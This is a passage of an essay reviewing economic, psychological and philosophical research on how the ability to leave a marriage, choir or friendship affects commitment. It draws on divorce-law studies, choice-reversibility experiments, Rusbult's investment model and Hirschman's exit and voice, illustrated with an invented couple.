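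All these changes are small, affecting between 1 and 2.5 couples in every hundred. That makes sense if the reform only slightly changed a marriage's chance of lasting, as the divorce figures suggest. In the invented example, a fall in that chance from 90% to 88% would not stop Ana or Ben from investing. It would affect only couples for whom investing was already barely worthwhile.

Stevenson can't tell whether the laws changed how couples behaved or which couples married. People might marry someone they are less sure of if they know they can leave, or they might become choosier because marriage now promises less. A newer study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Impact of Divorce Laws on the Equilibrium in the Marriage Market* (2024), found that unilateral divorce made newlyweds more likely to marry people similar to themselves. The study's model of marriage attributes most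 of the effect to choices people make when spouses share less risk and cooperate less. Some of the effect Stevenson measured may therefore come from a change in which couples married.

Data from the first two years of marriage also can't show whether couples gave up an investment or only postponed it. Less investment isn't always a loss, since a woman who keeps her job after the wedding may be taking a sensible precaution. Stevenson's *Divorce Law and Women's Labor Supply* reports that unilateral divorce raised employment among unmarried women as well as married ones. Perhaps single women were preparing for marriages they expected to be less secure. But something else in the states that allowed unilateral divorce may have drawn women into work, in which case the newlyweds' jobs are weaker evidence of how they saw their marriages.

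Whether couples own a home seems to depend on how property is divided at divorce as well as on how easy it is to leave. Home ownership rose by about three percentage points in states where courts stopped considering fault when dividing a couple's property. Unilateral divorce was associated with more home ownership in states where spouses owned property jointly or judges divided it as they thought fair, and with less where each spouse kept whatever was in his or her own name. Stevenson warns that few states with that last system changed their divorce law, so that result may be due to chance. But the pattern is what one would expect if people are willing to invest in a marriage that might end, provided they will get their share back.

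### What a way out is worth to someone who stays

The possibility of leaving can have drawbacks for a couple, but it can also be the main protection for a person in a bad marriage, even if she never leaves.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a wife would rate her life at 2 if she left her husband under the old law. She could walk out, but she would need his consent to remarry or claim her share of their savings. Under the new law she doesn't need his consent, and she would rate her life after leaving at 5. If her husband wants to keep her, he now has to make the marriage worth at least 5 to her. She may never have to mention divorce, but he has to believe she would leave, and he won't if he knows she would have nowhere to sleep.

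Economists disagree about whether marriages work like this. Some assume that spouses share a single set of preferences, in which case they have nothing to bargain over. Others think that spouses bargain, but that failing to agree leads to something like a week of silence rather than divorce. Divorce law would then make no difference to how they treat each other. If the law did change how people behaved in marriages that continued, that would be evidence that the ability to leave matters.

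In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (2006), Stevenson and Wolfers tested whether the possibility of leaving changes what partners do by looking at the most serious signs of an unhappy marriage. They compared 36 states and the District of Columbia, which introduced some form of unilateral divorce, with 14 states whose rules stayed the same.

The evidence on domestic violence comes from national surveys in 1976 and 1985 that asked couples how they settled conflicts. These surveys pick up slaps and shoves that people would never report to the police. About 12% of couples reported that the husband had been violent in the past year, and a similar share reported violence by the wife. Between the two surveys, violence by husbands fell by 1.7 percentage points in the reforming states and rose by 2.5 points in the others. The difference of about 4.3 points is roughly a third of the average rate.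 Violence by wives also fell, though the estimates were less consistent except for severe violence, such as kicking or using a weapon.

More than half of the 4.3 points comes from the rise in states that did not change their law, and the first survey had data from only eleven of those states. Most of the states that did change their law had done so before that survey, so there is no true baseline for them. The surveys also covered only couples who were living together, so some of the decline may have come from violent marriages ending. Stevenson and Wolfers think divorces rose too little to explain the whole decline. That is reasonable, although a large share of the few extra divorces could have ended violent marriages.

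The suicide data are better, because they come from death certificates for every year from 1964 to 1996. On average, about 54 women per million killed themselves each year. Over the twenty years after a reform, the rate among women averaged about 8% to 10% lower than it would otherwise have been, and by the end of that period it was 16% to 19% lower. The reforming states showed no unusual trend before the reforms. The decline was concentrated among women aged 25 to 65, the group we would expect divorce law to affect, with almost none among teenagers. Stevenson and Wolfers found no clear effect on men.

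They also estimated that about 10% fewer women were murdered by their husbands, but cautioned that the decline may have started before the laws changed. The result was also no longer statistically reliable when they compared it with the trend in other murders of women.

The gradual fall in suicide fits the bargaining explanation. If the law had helped only by releasing women from terrible marriages, most of the benefit should have come in the first few years, when divorces rose. Instead, the benefit grew for more than a decade. Stevenson and Wolfers infer that marriages themselves changed, through better treatment, better choices of spouse, or both.

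Goodman-Bacon (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, reanalysed the suicide result while investigating a flaw in how researchers commonly use the method. Kansas introduced unilateral divorce in 1969 and South Dakota in 1985. Part of the usual calculation compares South Dakota with Kansas, whose law didn't change in 1985. But if suicide in Kansas was still falling because of its own reform, South Dakota's reform will look ineffective, or even harmful.

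The usual calculation gave about 3 fewer suicides a year per million women. When Goodman-Bacon removed the comparisons between late reformers and earlier ones, the estimate rose to more than 5, so those comparisons had made the benefit look smaller than it was. Stevenson and Wolfers's year-by-year estimates largely avoid the problem because they don't reduce a growing effect to one number.

Other changes shrank or reversed the estimated fall in suicides. When Goodman-Bacon gave populous states more weight, the estimate shrank to 0.35 fewer suicides per million, mainly because of California. When he made the other states resemble the reforming ones in income, ratio of men to women, birth rate and infant mortality in 1960, it became an increase of about 1. When he compared reforming states only with one another, it became an increase of 2.4, but this was too imprecise to distinguish from zero,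 and he attributes it largely to the same flaw. He argues that such differences don't necessarily mean the original estimate was biased, since each version averages the states differently. That is fair, but the effect nearly vanishes when Californians count as much as everyone else, so it is less secure than Stevenson and Wolfers believed. The steady trend before the reforms and the pattern across ages still make it more likely than not that easier divorce saved some women's lives.

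### When only one partner can afford to go

A right to leave is of little use to someone who can't pay the rent alone. Susan Moller Okin, a political philosopher, argued in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) that marriage makes many women economically vulnerable through a series of choices that each seem sensible. A young woman who expects to bring up children chooses work that will fit around them, and such work usually pays less. Later, when a couple have to decide whose career to move for or who stays home with a sick toddler, they favor the husband's job because it pays more. She falls further behind, and after ten years she would lose far more than he would if they divorced.

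Okin thought that a spouse's ability to leave affected the marriage long before anyone considered ending it. She drew on the economist Albert Hirschman's argument that complaints carry more weight when the person making them could leave. A wife who can't afford to go has less say over how the couple spends money and who cleans the bathroom, even if her husband never mentions it.

Okin cited the sociologist Lenore Weitzman's finding that women's standard of living fell by 73% in the first year after a divorce while men's rose by 42%. Richard Peterson reanalysed Weitzman's data in 1996 and found that these figures were wrong, and that women's standard of living fell by 27% while men's rose by 10%. Okin's argument still holds, because it requires only that one spouse has considerably more to lose from divorce.

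Okin's argument also changes how one should see Ana's move. Ben's house is a relationship-specific investment, but so is Ana's decision to leave her work and friends. If they part in five years, he can sell the house, but she will have a five-year gap in her career. Ben's worry that she will hold something back is legitimate, but if she holds nothing back, she could end up like the wife Okin describes.

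Unilateral divorce can leave a dependent wife worse off. Suppose a husband would gain 10 from a divorce and his wife would lose 7. Under the old law he needed her consent, and he could offer her something between 7 and 10 to get it. Under the new law he can leave without offering anything, and she can't afford to pay him 10 to stay. The marriage ends in both cases, but she gets compensation only under the old law. Becker used this reasoning to argue that divorce law would affect who pays whom but not the number of divorces. He assumed that spouses can bargain at little cost, which is hard to believe of violent couples. But the example still shows that unilateral divorce gives power to whichever spouse wants to leave, who is sometimes the richer one.

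Where one spouse does most of the unpaid work, Okin wanted employers to divide the wages equally between the earner and the spouse at home, and she wanted both households to have the same standard of living after a divorce. Such rules could also make investing in a relationship safer. In the invented example, investing loses money on average when the chance of lasting is 60%. But if an investor got 1 back after a break-up, the average return would be 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4, and investing would break even. A partner who leaves would have to return only a quarter of what the other put in. The payment would make leaving more expensive for that partner, so the amount matters, but a couple could agree on it before either gives anything up.

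Money doesn't solve every problem of dependence. One feminist objection to Pettit's account of love is that its demands fall on men and women who already divide care unequally. If everyone expects women to do most of the nursing, comforting and remembering birthdays, a woman who loves her husband as Pettit describes will do more than her share, and her love will help keep an oppressive arrangement going. If she objects, she may also feel that she is failing to love him as she should.

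Pettit can reply that other reasons sometimes outweigh the reasons of love, but they seldom do on any one occasion. "I did it last time" is a poor reason for leaving a man with pneumonia to make his own soup. The unfairness builds up over many years, so it is easy to miss with a test that considers one situation at a time. Being able to leave helps a woman who does most of the caring less than it helps a frightened one, because she loves her husband and doesn't want to go, and she needs him to do more of the caring.

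### Having a way out without looking for someone else

The divorce reforms made it easier to leave a spouse and to replace one, although they didn't supply a new partner or make anyone look for one. An unhappy wife could already walk out under the old law, but the reforms gave her a claim on the couple's property and the right to marry again without her husband's agreement. Stevenson's data can't show whether the ease of leaving or the ease of remarrying discouraged newlyweds from investing.

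A woman whose husband hits her can make herself safer by threatening to leave if she has her share of the savings and a sister with a spare room, even if she has no other partner in mind. According to the same bargaining theory, a substitute partner would also strengthen her position. If Ana is with Ben but could be with Marco, Ben has to treat her well to keep her, though she loses that protection if Marco meets somebody else. Savings and a place to stay matter most when a relationship is bad, but Marco could be a reason for Ana to leave even if Ben treats her well. Ben therefore has more reason to hold back from the relationship because of Marco than because of Ana's savings.

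Searching has the weakest case of the three. In Burdett and colleagues' model, a relationship can become unstable just because each partner expects the other to look, even if divorce is difficult and no rival is waiting. Searching can still help someone who is unhappy or badly matched, and Ana has to look for work to avoid the dependence Okin describes. Healey's point that either partner can end a relationship with a sentence is reassuring only if both could afford to leave. But a job Ana could do from Ben's town would protect her without suggesting that she means to leave, while interviews in the city would give Ben some reason to postpone buying the house.

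The least supported step in the argument is that being able to leave makes spouses search for alternatives. None of the divorce studies recorded whether spouses who could leave more easily spent more time looking at other people or thought about them more often. Psychologists have studied attention to alternatives more directly.

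## What do experiments show about choices that stay open?

Psychologists cannot randomly decide which newlyweds are allowed to divorce. The closest experiments therefore use photographs, posters and small sums of money, and most of the evidence about real couples comes from surveys.

### Prints and posters

In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught 64 Harvard students to take and print black-and-white photographs. Each student took twelve pictures of things that mattered to them at Harvard, printed two, and rated how much they preferred one print to the other. The experimenter then asked for one of the prints, supposedly as an example of student work for the project's headquarters in England. She told some students that she would send it that night and they couldn't change their minds, and told the others that she would keep it for a few days and phone before sending it,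 in case they wanted to swap.

About three days later, students who could not swap prints had grown fonder of the one they kept, relative to the one they gave up, than students who still could. The effect was moderate (r = 0.45). Gilbert and Ebert's analysis excluded the one student who wanted to swap. About a week after the deadline, the gap remained but fell just short of statistical significance. Other students, who only predicted how they would feel, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

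Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people first try to change what they don't like, and change how they think about it only when that fails. A woman bored by a first date doesn't arrange a second one, but a woman bored by her husband at dinner is more likely to remember how kind he is. If she could easily replace him, she might never think of his kindness.

The main comparison used only 25 students. They also knew before they chose whether the choice was final, so those who couldn't swap may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore asked 60 other students to rank nine art posters and take home either their third or their fourth choice. The experimenter told them only afterwards whether they could exchange it during the next month. Fifteen minutes later, students who couldn't exchange their poster ranked it about 0.7 of a place higher on average than before, while those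 who could exchange it ranked it about the same. More careful choosing can't explain this difference, but the comparison used only 29 students and barely reached statistical significance.

Gilbert and Ebert also described the poster study to 89 students and asked which version they would rather take part in. Two-thirds chose the one that allowed an exchange. Ana might also welcome an assistant that keeps her options open and never notice that she is less pleased with what she has.

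The students who could change their minds, though, had a specific substitute, much as Ana has Marco and the birthday messages. The other print was in a desk drawer, and a phone call would remind them of it. Nobody could return a print and go home with nothing. The results therefore count against keeping a replacement ready, but they don't show that merely being able to leave makes people less satisfied.

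It also isn't always good to become content with something you can't change. The same process could lead a woman with no money of her own to put up with a husband who frightens her. Gilbert and Ebert say that someone who had to choose a job or a marriage partner without knowing much beforehand might well be happier if she could choose again. Ana has known Ben for six years, so this is a weaker reason for her to keep her options open than it would be for someone who got engaged after a month.

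*Keeping one's options open* (2011) reports two experiments on why a reversible choice might be less satisfying. In the first, words connected with a decision came to mind more readily while people could still change it. In the second, people who had made a reversible decision felt more regret and had less spare working memory (the capacity to hold and use information for a short time). The proposed explanation is that they were still thinking about the options. This is plausible, but the photography students who could swap said they had thought about their prints roughly as much as the others had, with averages of about 5.5 and 5.3 on a nine-point scale. Either they didn't notice how much they were thinking about the prints, or something else made them less satisfied.

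*Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), a review article, describes the earlier evidence as unequivocal. *Having second thoughts*, a doctoral thesis, notes that very few studies had compared reversible and irreversible decisions. A handful of small studies can agree and still exaggerate an effect, especially if journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect. A large repeat of the photography experiment, with its analysis fixed in advance, would be more useful than another review.

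### Paying to keep a door open

The photography students didn't have to do anything to keep their second print available, but friends and former lovers usually drift away if nobody calls them. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) designed a computer game to find out how much people will give up to stop an option from disappearing.

The game had three doors, each leading to a room where a mouse click earned a few cents. Players had 100 clicks, and moving to another room used one up. For some players all three doors stayed available, while for the others a door shrank whenever they clicked elsewhere and vanished for good after 15 clicks without a visit. A single visit restored a shrinking door to full size. In the first experiment, with 157 players, the rooms paid the same on average, so the best strategy was to choose one and stay there. Players whose doors could vanish switched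 rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 for players whose doors stayed. They gave up about 14% of what they could have earned, compared with 8% for the other group.

These players didn't know what the rooms paid, so some of their switching was a reasonable way to find out. In a second experiment, with 105 players, Shin and Ariely let some of them practise first and told others that the rooms paid the same on average. Players switched somewhat less as a result, but the threat of losing a door made just as much difference. Some players went to a threatened room, clicked once and came straight back, which used up three clicks and gave them almost no information. In a third experiment, with 86 players, the effect persisted even when every switch cost an extra three cents.

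In their fourth experiment, Shin and Ariely tested whether players valued having a choice later or just disliked seeing a door disappear. They let some players bring back a vanished door, and one group could do this for free, so letting a door close had no consequences. That group still switched 10.4 times on average, compared with 6.1 times for players whose doors never closed. Shin and Ariely conclude that aversion to loss played a larger part than a desire for flexibility. If they are right, Ana might answer Marco's messages every week because she would feel a pang if he gave up on her, even though she doesn't want to be with him and could find him again if she changed her mind.

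However, the experiment had only 91 players in five groups, and people who dislike losing something may also doubt that they will get it back.

Two other research groups repeated the game and got the same basic result, but both thought the players were more sensible than Shin and Ariely had suggested. In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks each. They expected people to let some doors go when there were too many to look after. When the rooms paid the same on average, people kept trying to save several doors, and most still had four to six at the end. When some rooms paid much better than others, people found the good ones and usually kept only one to three. So people are worst at letting go when their options are hard to tell apart. These numbers are rough because each group had only eight people.

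Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, argued that the case for keeping options open depends on whether using an option depletes or improves it. A patch of berries runs out, so an animal that feeds there needs to know of another. Skill in a language improves with practice, so someone who studies four at once may never speak any of them well. Neth and colleagues counted friendships and other relationships among the options that improve with use.

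In a test of the idea, 63 students gambled in three imaginary casinos. Rumour had it that the longer a player stayed, the more the slot machines paid in one casino and the less they paid in another, while payouts in the third stayed the same. In fact, all the machines behaved identically. In the casino with supposedly steady payouts, the threat of losing a room raised the average number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9, which confirms the original effect. The threat had a much larger effect when players expected payouts to fall, and players switched least when they expected payouts to rise.

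If Ana thinks her life with Ben gets better the more she puts into it, she has good reason to let Marco go, and the results from the casino players suggest that she would find it easier. But some relationships get worse for reasons unrelated to how much either person puts in, as when one of them starts drinking. Someone who thinks this is likely is no more irrational to keep an alternative than a homeowner is to buy fire insurance.

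Unlike the doors in the game, people can be affected by being kept as an option. A player who visits a second room loses a few cents and can return to the first room, which hasn't changed. Ben may not be the same if he finds out about the messages, and Marco may spend two years waiting for a woman who only wanted to avoid losing him.

### Choosing from a long list

Knutson (2017) reports in *Online dating study shows too many choices can lead to dissatisfaction* that Jonathan D'Angelo and Catalina Toma asked 152 undergraduates to choose a potential partner from dating profiles. Some students saw 24 profiles and others saw six, and some could change their choice afterwards while others could not. A week later, students who had chosen from 24 profiles were less satisfied than those who had chosen from six. The least satisfied were those who had chosen from 24 and could change their choice.

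D'Angelo and Toma's experiment is the closest anyone has come to repeating the photography study with people in place of prints, but being able to change had a clear effect only when there were many alternatives. Reversible choices may bother people only when they have many alternatives, or the effect may have appeared in one of several groups by chance. Whether having more options causes dissatisfaction is also uncertain. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments, most of them about consumer goods, in "Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?" (2010). They found that offering people more options had almost no effect on average, though results varied greatly between experiments.

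In *A Rejection Mind-Set* (2020), Tila Pronk and Jaap Denissen describe three studies in which people accepted or rejected potential partners one after another. The chance that someone would accept a partner fell by 27% on average between the first and the last. Pronk and Denissen attributed the decline to people growing less satisfied with the pictures and more pessimistic about their own chances. According to *Replication data for A rejection mind-set* (Pronk and Denissen, 2020), one of the studies used pictures of people who were actually available and counted the matches. For women, the decline in acceptance also meant fewer matches as they went on.

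A person looking at a long run of faces might also just get bored, and someone who has already accepted ten people has less reason to accept an eleventh. Pronk and Denissen studied people who were looking for a partner, so their results don't show that Ana would be just as dismissive of the man she has been living with.

Michael Rosenfeld's "Marriage, Choice, and Couplehood in the Age of the Internet" (2017) used surveys that followed thousands of American couples over several years. Couples who met online were no more likely to break up than other couples, and heterosexual couples who met online married sooner. If choosing from a long list of possible partners did lasting damage, we would expect couples who met that way to break up more often. Rosenfeld doesn't claim that the internet caused either result. People who join a dating site may be keener to settle down than people who meet at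 a party, which could hide some harm from long lists.

Newer evidence is less reassuring. In "Meeting Partners Online Is Related to Lower Relationship Satisfaction and Love" (2025), Marta Kowal and colleagues surveyed 6,646 people in 50 countries and found that those who met their partners online reported less satisfaction and love. Rosenfeld's results may differ because much of his data dates from before most people used swiping apps. But Kowal and colleagues surveyed people only once, so couples who met online could be slightly less satisfied and still just as likely to stay together.

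Neither survey directly tests the worry about Ana, because where a couple met doesn't show how many alternatives they see now. Two people who met on an app and deleted it that month see fewer alternatives than a couple who met at church and now spend their evenings on social media with people they used to date.

### Couples who already have each other

The main psychological theory of why couples stay together is the investment model, which Caryl Rusbult developed in the early 1980s. It treats commitment as the result of three things:

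commitment = satisfaction + investments − quality of alternatives

Satisfaction is how good the relationship is compared with what someone expects. Investments are what they have put into it or would lose by leaving, such as shared friends or a house. The model predicts that Ana will become less committed to Ben if Marco becomes available, even if Ben hasn't changed.

Rusbult measured all this with questionnaires. By commitment she meant how strongly someone intends to stay in the relationship and feels attached to it. Raz and Calhoun meant something different, since on their accounts a commitment that shrank whenever Marco became single would hardly be a commitment. Rusbult's model describes how people come to feel on average, so some of them may still have a settled intention that Marco doesn't affect.

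Rusbult's model also defines "alternatives" broadly, to include friends, family and living alone as well as other partners. A woman who would be happy on her own could therefore get the same score for alternatives as a woman who has another man waiting, though only the second has a substitute for her partner.

The model fits the surveys well. Benjamin Le and Christopher Agnew combined 60 samples with more than 11,000 people in "Commitment and Its Theorized Determinants" (2003). Satisfaction correlated most strongly with commitment (0.68). People who thought they had good alternatives were less committed (−0.48), and people who had invested more were more committed (0.46). Together, the three factors accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation in commitment. Less committed people were also more likely to break up. Paulina Tran, Madeline Judge and Yoshihisa Kashima updated the analysis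 in 2019 with many more samples and found the same pattern. People reported their commitment and its supposed causes in the same questionnaire, so part of the fit may reflect a general tendency to describe a relationship as good or bad.

High commitment in this sense isn't always worth protecting. In "Remaining in an Abusive Relationship" (1995), Rusbult and John Martz studied women at a shelter for victims of domestic violence. Women with less money and education, and therefore fewer places to go, were more committed to the men who had hurt them, and the more committed women were more likely to go back. An assistant that tried to raise Ana's commitment score could do so by leaving her with nowhere else to live.

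Rusbult also thought that commitment affects how people judge their alternatives. "Resisting Temptation" (1989), which she wrote with Dennis Johnson, describes research in which students rated people who had supposedly signed up for a computer dating service. The more committed students were to their own partners, the less appealing they found the person they were rating, especially when that person was very attractive and therefore more of a threat. If Marco moves into the next street and Ana decides that he has become a little smug, her commitment to her own partner may be the reason.

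This helps explain how people can live among attractive strangers without constantly reconsidering their marriages. It also means that when someone tells a researcher she has no good alternatives, her answer may reflect her commitment more than the people she knows.

In "Inattentive and Contented" (1997), Rowland Miller asked whether committed people notice other possible partners. He gave students in dating relationships a questionnaire about how often they paid attention to alternatives, and timed how long some of them looked at photographs of attractive strangers. Students who reported paying more attention to alternatives looked at the photographs for longer, and were less satisfied and less committed. When Miller checked two months later which couples were still together, none of his other measures had predicted break-ups better than attention to alternatives.

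Two months is short, and student relationships often end anyway. The result also concerns comparing a partner with alternatives rather than being able to leave. Most of these students could have left easily, but they differed in whether they were looking at alternatives.

Jayson Dibble and Michelle Drouin use the term "back burner" for someone a person stays in touch with partly to keep open the chance of a future romance or sex. A back burner is a substitute in the strict sense. In their 2014 survey of several hundred American students, many of those with partners also had back burners. Students with more back burners thought their alternatives were better, but they weren't clearly less committed to their partners. Perhaps many of these contacts mean very little, such as a joke sent to an old girlfriend twice a year. People who keep back burners may also prefer not to describe themselves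 as uncommitted. The survey doesn't support the strong claim that any substitute kept in reserve weakens the present relationship.

### Does looking around cause the trouble?

Suppose Ana reads Miller's study and realizes that she has been looking at other men. Looking may be weakening her commitment to Ben. Or her commitment may have already weakened for other reasons, leaving her more inclined to look. Or Ben may have become so irritable that she both looks around and wants to leave, in which case she could stop looking and still want to go. Miller would have found the same results in all three cases, but Ana ought to respond differently in each.

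A survey taken at one time can't show whether looking at alternatives lowers commitment or low commitment leads people to look. Following couples for longer helps, because a cause has to come before its effect. Rusbult did this in a 1983 study of a few dozen students over about seven months. Alternatives came to look worse to students who stayed in their relationships and better to those who left. Students whose partners left them had kept investing while their own alternatives declined, which is roughly what Ben fears about the house. But these changes happened together, so the study doesn't show which came first. A more convincing study would survey the same people every week and check whether someone like Ana becomes less committed in the weeks after she looks around more than usual, or looks around more in the weeks after her commitment drops. The results could still be misleading if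 something else, such as a bad holiday with Ben, affected looking first and commitment later.

Psychologists have used random assignment to deal with this problem, testing effects in both directions. In "Automatic Inattention to Attractive Alternatives" (2008), Jon Maner and colleagues asked people in relationships to write about their love for their partner or another happy experience. Those who wrote about love paid less attention to attractive faces in a quick visual task afterward. So feelings for a partner can affect where people look, at least for a few minutes.

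The evidence that looking at alternatives affects feelings is weaker. Douglas Kenrick and colleagues reported in 1994 that men who had just seen profiles of attractive women described themselves as less committed to their partners. Women reacted similarly to profiles of socially dominant men. In a better-known experiment that Kenrick's group reported in 1989, men who had looked at magazine centrefolds said they were less in love with their wives or girlfriends. Rhonda Balzarini and colleagues repeated the 1989 experiment three times, with larger samples and a plan registered in advance, and reported in 2017 that they did not find the effect. Their results are a good reason not to rely heavily on the 1994 finding, though they don't refute it, because that study used profiles instead of nudes.

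Preventing people from looking can even backfire. In "Forbidden Fruit" (2011), Nathan DeWall and colleagues gave people in relationships a computer task that subtly drew their attention away from attractive faces. Afterwards these people were less satisfied with their relationships, less committed to them and more tolerant of infidelity than people whose attention had been left alone. DeWall and colleagues think people benefit from ignoring alternatives when they do it because they are happy, but resent having the restriction imposed on them, even if they don't notice it. This experiment was also short and deserves the same caution as Kenrick's. If the result holds up, Ben would gain nothing by asking Ana's assistant to hide Marco from her.

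Another approach is to find situations where some people meet more potential partners for reasons unrelated to how they feel about their marriages. Caroline Uggla and Gunnar Andersson used Danish population registers to do this in "Higher Divorce Risk When Mates Are Plentiful?" (2018). People were more likely to divorce if they worked in a sector with a larger share of the opposite sex. Having more female coworkers doesn't make it easier for a man to get divorced, so the result is about possible substitutes rather than ease of leaving. However, nobody assigned these people to their jobs, so other differences between sectors could explain the result. Restaurants, for example, employ both men and women, but they also keep staff working until two in the morning, which may strain a marriage.

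So far, the evidence that committed people look around less is stronger than the evidence that looking around makes people less committed. The second claim may still be true, because the experiments last minutes and Ana would be getting suggestions for years. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some volunteers with partners to receive regular reminders of people they might have been with, continue for months, and measure both partners' commitment before and after. Another group could receive help with savings or housing instead, which would make it easier to leave without reminding them of anyone else. Few ethics committees would approve the reminders, so it would be easier to run that part in reverse, by paying dating-app users who have partners to delete the apps for six months.

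## What happens to friendships and communities when they are easy to leave?

Ana's decision affects more people than Ben and Marco. On Tuesdays she sings in a choir that has met in the same church hall in the city for ninety years. She will have to give it up if she moves to Ben's town, though that town has a choir too. Leaving a choir is much easier than leaving a husband, because it takes no lawyer and hardly any explanation. A member can just stop turning up, and many friendships end the same way.

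### Leaving or complaining

Suppose Ana's choir gets worse because its new conductor arrives late and chooses dull music. The members can leave, or they can complain and try to change things. Albert Hirschman, whose work Okin applied to marriage, called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Either might work, since the conductor may notice the empty chairs or listen to a complaint.

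Hirschman started from a puzzle about the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad even though trucks were taking their freight, including peanuts that had to travel hundreds of miles to the ports. An economist would expect this competition to make the railways improve. But the government covered their losses, so losing customers didn't worry the managers much, and the customers who switched to trucks were the ones who would otherwise have complained the most.

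He thought the same thing happened in schools. When a public school gets worse, the parents who care most about education notice first. If they can afford a good private school, they also leave first, and the public school loses the people who would have gone to meetings and demanded better teachers. In the choir, the best singers mind the wrong notes most. If there is a better choir nearby, they will join it, and the singers who remain may hardly notice anything wrong.

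Loyalty slows this down because loyal members stay longer, hoping that they or somebody else can put things right. Hirschman thought loyalty was most useful where it looked least rational, as when people are devoted to a club or football team that closely resembles its rivals. If Ana's choir were the only one within fifty miles, she would probably stay and argue even without loyalty, but when there is another just like it down the road, only loyalty keeps her there long enough to argue.

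As in the marriages Okin described, though, a complaint is usually effective only if the person making it can threaten to leave. So Hirschman wanted members to be able to leave but reluctant to, and he doubted that any fixed balance between the two would stay right for long.

He later qualified the argument. In a 1993 article on East Germany, he wrote that for decades discontented people had weakened the opposition at home by escaping to the West, much as his theory implied. In 1989, however, seeing thousands leave through Hungary helped prompt people who meant to stay to protest in the streets. In another article, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he reconsidered his assumption that the time and effort of complaining are always a burden. Sometimes people enjoy the effort itself. A singer, for example, may enjoy organizing a revolt against the conductor more than singing.

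In the railway and school examples, people could leave and also had a substitute, since the shippers had trucks and the parents had another school. A mother who could withdraw her son but had nowhere better to send him would have good reason to keep going to the school's meetings. A good alternative nearby therefore draws away more of a group's critics than the mere right to leave does, although it also makes their threats to leave more believable.

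### This choir and not another

Ana's loyalty is useful to the choir, but she goes on Tuesdays because it is her choir. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable could replace it.

Cohen gave three grounds for this bias, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains the essay. First, a thing can have personal value because of its relation to someone, as the choir would for Ana if her father had sung in it. Second, it can have particular value, which means it is worth valuing as the particular good thing it is. Someone who had never sung could value the choir in this way and be sorry if a richer and more tuneful one replaced it. Third, Cohen thought people should accept some things as they find them instead of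 shaping everything to suit themselves. He spent most of the essay on the second.

Cohen's own example was All Souls College, Oxford, where he was a professor and which he was fond of. The editor's introduction, from Princeton University Press, explains that he replaced it with a fictional liberal arts college late in the writing, and that the book restores the original. His argument would work with either college.

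Cohen didn't think the bias should always win, and he accepted that people who keep what they have give up whatever extra value the replacement would have brought. Consequentialists might reply that they can explain the bias without his account. Sass (2021) points out in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that they can count a thing's historical significance as part of its value. Ana's choir, with its ninety years of concerts, would then be worth more than a new one with better voices, but a choir with a hundred and twenty years of concerts would be worth even more.

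In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) compares three explanations of Cohen's intuition and prefers one he calls object-affecting. On this view, closing the choir would be bad for that choir, and founding a better one elsewhere would do nothing to make up for this. That fits how the members would feel, although it is odd to think of things going well or badly for a choir apart from the people in it.

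In "Relationships and Responsibilities" (1997), Samuel Scheffler argued that valuing a relationship for its own sake partly consists in seeing the other person's needs as giving you reasons to act that a stranger's needs don't. If a woman says she treasures a friendship but thinks her friend's burst pipe gives her no more reason to come round than anyone else's, she doesn't treasure it, or at least not as Badhwar and Whiting think friends should. Scheffler later made a similar case for traditions, which connect people with those who came before them and those who will come after. Ana has a reason to turn up on a wet Tuesday because she belongs to this choir. She has no such reason to sing with the choir in Ben's town unless she joins it, though it may need altos more badly.

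Scheffler considered two objections to this view of relationships. The first is that people never chose many of their ties, which may be a burden to them. A young man who grows up in a strict religious community, for example, may hear every week how much he owes it. Scheffler replied that nobody can choose all the relationships that shape their life, and that only those a person has good reason to value create special responsibilities. In principle this frees the young man from a community that degrades him, but his elders will insist that he has good reason to value it, and if he disagrees he will need somewhere else to live. According to Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a short guide to Hirschman's book, it is a sign of oppression when people can neither leave a group nor speak up in it.

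The second objection is that loyalty is unfair to outsiders. If the people of a town give jobs to their cousins and fellow parishioners, a newcomer who has no friends there also misses out on the jobs. Scheffler took this objection seriously and didn't claim that the value of relationships was enough to answer it.

### People who move often

Psychologists have tested whether people become less loyal when their ties are easy to leave, and they have measured ease of leaving in two ways. In-Mind's *How to win (and lose) friendships across cultures* distinguishes residential mobility, which is how much people move house, from relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. A soldier's family may have to move every two years, while a man who has always lived on the same street may be able to change his friends whenever he likes.

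Omri Gillath and Lucas Keefer suspected that people who move often come to see their friends, like their belongings, as disposable. *Generalizing disposability* (2016) reports four studies of people recruited online and on campuses, according to University of Kansas' *Throwaway culture can include friendships, researcher says* (2016). In the first study, people who were more willing to throw objects away were also more willing to end relationships. In the second, people who had moved more were more willing to dispose of objects, which was in turn linked to a greater willingness to end social ties. In the third, some participants imagined relocating to make them feel more mobile, and this had the same effect. The fourth suggested that moving matters because of how it affects relationships, not only because people have to pack.

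The third study is the most informative because the participants' own histories can't explain the result. But it measured only what people said they were willing to do, and saying that friends are replaceable is easier than replacing one. The link between people's attitudes to sofas and to friends is also less certain than the effect of moving, since some people may be unsentimental about both.

In "Residential Mobility Moderates Preferences for Egalitarian Versus Loyal Helpers" (2012), Janetta Lun, Shigehiro Oishi and Elizabeth Tenney asked people to judge helpers who put their friends first and helpers who treated friends and strangers alike. People who had moved more often had a weaker preference for the loyal helpers. This makes sense because a neighbour who helps only his friends won't help a newcomer whose car won't start.

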